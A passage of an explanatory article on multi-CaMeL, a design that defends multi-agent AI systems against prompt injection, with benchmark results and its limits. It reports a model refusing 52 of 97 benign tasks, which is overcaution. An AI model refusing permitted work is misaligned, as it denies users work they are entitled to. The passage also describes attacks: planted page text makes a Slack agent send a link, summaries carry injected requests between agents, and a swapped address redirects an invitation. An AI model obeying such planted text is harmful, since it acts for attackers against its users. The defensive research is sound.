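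- *If it has a child*, some request makes it read a page and then give the child a task that depends on the page. Whoever wrote the page can now influence the child's plan.
- *If it has a parent*, some request makes the parent ask for a page and then give the same agent another task that depends on the answer. This happens whenever an orchestrator asks for a web page and then sends the agent to follow up something mentioned there. Whoever wrote the page can now influence the web agent's own next plan.

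In a deeper tree, the user's request first has to pass down through other agents. The paper does not explicitly describe this step, but the second part of the assumption covers it.

The theorem shows only that some request breaks the system, and users might rarely make such a request. It also counts any dependence as a failure. If the orchestrator copies a due date from a PDF into a task, the email agent's plan formally depends on the PDF, although a date cannot contain an instruction to send an email. More generally, security properties can be lost when components are combined. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls this a classical fact and shows that it also applies to systems that check an agent's tool calls one at a time.

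### Systems that break the assumption

The assumption seems mild for general-purpose agents, since an orchestrator would be of little value if it could never use one agent's answer in another's task. A narrower system can be deliberately designed to violate it.

*L3M* (2026) describes software for running agents under limits that are partly proved by computer. In one example, an agent sorts bug reports without reading them, because anyone can write one. A small program gives each report to a new subagent, which has no project files or network access and has to decide whether the report describes a particular kind of fault. The program converts the reply to *yes*, *no* or *unclear*, treating anything unexpected as *unclear*.

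The subagent therefore cannot return the report's text, so the first part of the assumption fails. The report's author controls at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits per report. The sorting agent could still base its request to another agent on the answer, but this allows only three different requests, and a developer could write all three into a plan in advance. The answer can still be wrong, as *L3M* acknowledges.

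*APPA* (2026) similarly lets an agent start a disposable branch of itself to read untrusted data, and restricts the shape of what the branch can return. Both designs resemble the fixed message formats and have the same drawback, which is that a reply limited to one of three words could not hold a summary of the job applicants.

### A message and separate variables

Multi-CaMeL lets an agent pass on the whole summary, but separately from the request. Each call to a child agent has two parts. The *message* is the request, which the child's privileged model reads. The *variables* are named values, which that model can use in its program without reading them.

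One task in the researchers' benchmark asks the system to look at a website belonging to someone called Dora and send Dora feedback on Slack. These are simplified versions of the two calls:

```
INDIVIDUAL CAMEL                    MULTI-CAMEL

slack_agent(                        slack_agent(
  message = "Send Dora this           message = "Send the recipient
    message: " + feedback               the provided content.",
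)                                     variables = {

"recipient": "Dora",

"content": feedback
                                      }
                                    )
```

With multi-CaMeL, the Slack agent's privileged model writes a program that fetches `content` and sends it to `recipient`, without knowing what either contains. The parent's instructions tell it to use variables for anything that came from a tool. Since a model might not comply, the interpreter is also meant to enforce two rules:

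- No message may depend on the output of a tool.
- When a value passes to another agent, the record of its sources and permitted readers goes with it.

The rule about messages is enough to give the whole system control-flow integrity. The user's request determines the top agent's program, including every message in it. Each message determines the program of the child that receives it, and so on down the tree. Replacing every call with the child's program would produce a single large plan that depends only on the user's request. The theorem no longer applies, because a parent can pass on a result but cannot make it part of an instruction. The rule about records allows policies to work across agents.

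In the invoice example, the orchestrator would ask the email agent to send the provided summary to the accounts department, and would attach the reader agent's report as a variable. The planted request would reach the accounts department as a sentence in the summary. The email agent would not search the mailbox, because its privileged model would never read that sentence.

The restriction on messages applies to every tool, including trustworthy ones. If the orchestrator looks up a supplier in the company's own records, it has to pass the name as a variable too, so the email agent must plan its work without access to the supplier's name.

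Python programmers have a similar rule for databases. In *PEP 675*, Srinivasan and Bleaney propose a type called `LiteralString` for text that a program builds entirely from strings in its own source code. A database function that requires this type accepts a command with a fixed ending added, but not one with a visitor's input pasted in. In a sample of open-source projects using one common database library, about a third of the calls passed a variable that could have been unsafe. Python's type checkers apply the rule before a program runs, and programmers can ignore the warning. Multi-CaMeL's interpreter applies it while the program runs, an approach that Srinivasan and Bleaney consider more robust.

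They also explain why a sanitizer could not do this job for SQL. An HTML sanitizer can make its output inert, but a database command still has to run after cleaning, and no sanitizer can reliably identify which parts are harmless. The same is true of a task for another agent. But a Python programmer writes the fixed strings once and can review them, whereas CaMeL's privileged model writes new ones for every request.

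The paper prints a full run of the Dora task under each design. With individual CaMeL, the orchestrator pasted the text of the web page into the Slack agent's task, and the Slack agent followed an instruction on the page to send a link to a third person. With multi-CaMeL, the attack failed and the paper counts the task as completed. But the two runs used different attacks, so they can't be compared directly. In the multi-CaMeL run, the orchestrator had also written its feedback in advance, praising the "clean design" of a site that no model had looked at. The only content taken from the page was Dora's email address, which was passed to the Slack agent as a variable.

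### Attacks on MultiAgentDojo

To test many more attacks, Peters-Gill and colleagues converted AgentDojo into MultiAgentDojo by dividing each suite's tools among two to four specialized agents under an orchestrator. The workspace suite, for example, became an email agent, a calendar agent and a drive agent. The change did not make the tasks harder. The paper reports that models completed an average of 0.7 percentage points more tasks than on AgentDojo, though the five results in its table average to no difference.

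Each model then faced all 949 pairings of a task with an attacker's goal, under each of three arrangements.

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Individual CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

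Individual CaMeL accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The remaining 0.2% is about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, roughly five on GPT-4.1 and four on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all of them were boundary laundering. The difference between nine and none would be unlikely to be chance if the runs were independent, but the nine may come from a few tasks in which the orchestrator happened to paste a web page into a message. The constructed attack and the proof are much stronger evidence that protecting each agent separately is not enough.

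The 0.2% is also a poor estimate of the risk to a real company. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed templates, as *PI-Hunter* (2026) describes, and they are meant to take over the agent that reads them. CaMeL prevents that, so an attack can succeed only if an orchestrator copies its text into another agent's task. An attacker who knew this would write something that any summary would include, such as the "note from the supplier" in the invoice.

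GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that it is immune, because adaptive attackers in a large contest succeeded against every leading model tested. GPT-5.5 had also obeyed a planted request passed between agents in the experiment by He and colleagues.

The paper reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even when they contained no attack. Since it completed 67 of the 97 without CaMeL, the 52 presumably include every task it refused under any of the three arrangements. The researchers suspect that the model associated the tasks with a well-known injection benchmark. A refused task cannot leak anything, so refusals may also have lowered the attack success rates in Fable 5's row.

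### The cost in completed tasks

The researchers measured utility on MultiAgentDojo and on *AssetOpsBench*, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment such as data-centre chillers. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote its 141 tasks with reliability engineers and built four specialist agents, which handle sensor readings, types of failure, forecasts and work orders. A language model judges whether each task succeeded. In one task, the user asks which of a chiller's sensors could help detect an overheating compressor. In a multi-CaMeL run, the orchestrator got the list of sensors from one specialist and passed it to another as a variable.

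Each cell shows the share of tasks completed with no CaMeL, individual CaMeL and multi-CaMeL, in that order. These tests included no attacks.

| Model | AssetOpsBench | MultiAgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4%, 67.0%, 67.9% | 69.1%, 53.6%, 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5%, 82.1%, 79.5% | 86.6%, 73.2%, 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2%, 64.3%, 48.2% | 78.4%, 38.1%, 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9%, 55.4%, 50.9% | 76.3%, 42.3%, 26.8% |
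| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3%, 20.5%, 26.8% | 27.8%, 13.4%, 7.2% |

On AssetOpsBench, individual CaMeL lowered performance by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for those two. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the further drop modest and expect the total drop to shrink as models improve.

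Results are worse on MultiAgentDojo, where the further loss averages 8.7 points. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each completed at least about a third fewer tasks than with individual CaMeL. The results probably differ because 99 of AssetOpsBench's 141 tasks need only one specialist, so specialists have little to pass to each other. MultiAgentDojo is probably the better guide for a company whose agents depend on each other's results.

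Stronger models seem to lose less performance with CaMeL. Of the 45 tasks that Fable 5 did not refuse, it completed 84.4% with either version of CaMeL and 91.1% without it. But five models are too few to establish a trend, and on AssetOpsBench individual CaMeL reduced Fable 5's performance about four times as much as GPT-5.5's.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the orchestrator had to plan before seeing any data. Sometimes a specialist could not find readings for the requested machine or dates and returned the nearest ones it had. An ordinary orchestrator could have noticed the substitution, but the CaMeL program continued with the wrong data.

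The main AssetOpsBench results exclude 29 tasks for which the necessary data does not exist. The researchers excluded them because the judge would be grading how a model reports a failure, but that is sometimes the purpose of the task. One excluded task asks for a forecast for a chiller that was not running, and Patel and colleagues designed it so that the agent has to recognize and report the problem. A plan written in advance is likely to handle such surprises badly, so the exclusions may make both versions of CaMeL look better than they are.

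*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) proposes a more flexible fix. A subagent may read untrusted data and keep using tools, but the software then restricts which tools it can call. The outer agent receives the subagent's answer in a labelled form, and inspecting that answer puts the outer agent under the same kind of restriction. The subagent can react to what it reads, which a CaMeL agent can do only if its program already has a suitable branch.

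### Attacks on data, and gaps in the interpreter

Because the tests used no policies, they do not show how well multi-CaMeL would stop attacks on data. Such an attack would be possible in the Dora task, where the Slack agent invited Dora to the company's workspace at the email address on her page. Anyone who could edit the page could substitute their own address and receive the invitation. The system would still have control-flow integrity, because the planned actions would be the same.

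Multi-CaMeL at least makes a remedy possible, because the address keeps the record of its origin when it reaches the Slack agent. A policy could require the user's approval before the agent invites anyone whose address came from a web page. The downsides of such policies in a multi-agent system are unknown.

The interpreter's record of dependencies also matters more in multi-CaMeL than in the original CaMeL, where a gap in the record could weaken a policy. A gap could now let untrusted text into a message and defeat control-flow integrity itself. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherited the gap involving branches that do not run. This gap would rarely matter in practice.

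The other gap that Garby and colleagues found is more worrying. CaMeL's interpreter could treat a text as trusted after a program had inserted an untrusted value into it, which is what happens when a program pastes a summary into a message. The multi-CaMeL paper does not mention this gap, so it is unclear whether the new interpreter closes it. The zero attack success rate does not show that the gap is closed, because the models may simply have followed their instructions to use variables. The proof is unaffected because it assumes that the interpreter enforces the rule.

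Even a perfect record would miss some leaks. Pandey and colleagues describe an assistant that may tell outsiders when the user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers different times depending on whether a busy slot is an ordinary meeting or a confidential interview. Each offer is acceptable on its own and contains no private text for a label to follow. The leak is visible only when someone compares two runs that differ only in why the user is busy. The researchers prove that a monitor cannot detect any leak of this kind if it examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm.

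### Beyond trees

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each agent has at most one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues think that extending it to agents with several parents would be manageable if such an agent started a new conversation for each parent. Carrying a conversation over from one parent to the next could expose the agent's privileged model to untrusted text.

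Agents that share a memory, leave messages in a queue or talk to each other as equals are harder to protect. They may have no top agent whose request fixes the plan, and no single call where an interpreter could separate the message from the variables. The researchers propose a general principle, that text should never become more trusted by passing from one agent to another, but they have not built or proved anything for these systems.

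A simulation suggests that keeping labels on data would hamper agents there. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) modelled agents with permanent memories, without using any language models. Once a simulated agent had handled sensitive data, everything it did afterwards counted as sensitive. They ran 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each on differently connected groups of agents and measured the share of calls labelled sensitive. A cautious policy might block such calls.

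Labels spread least when every agent could talk directly to every other. With five working agents and four sensitive calls per task, an arrangement with a central orchestrator labelled about 5 percentage points more calls than the ideal arrangement, and a hierarchy with managers about 4 points more. In both, data passes through agents that don't need it but keep its label. Adding agents slowed the spread, but when all could talk to each other, the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. No arrangement stopped the spread, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need a safe way to remove labels.

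Multi-CaMeL avoids this problem in a tree of agents because it labels values rather than agents, and because each child agent starts without a memory. Developers who give their agents persistent memories would lose part of that advantage. They may also have a multi-agent system without having planned one, since Trail of Bits points out that one can emerge whenever several agents share an environment.
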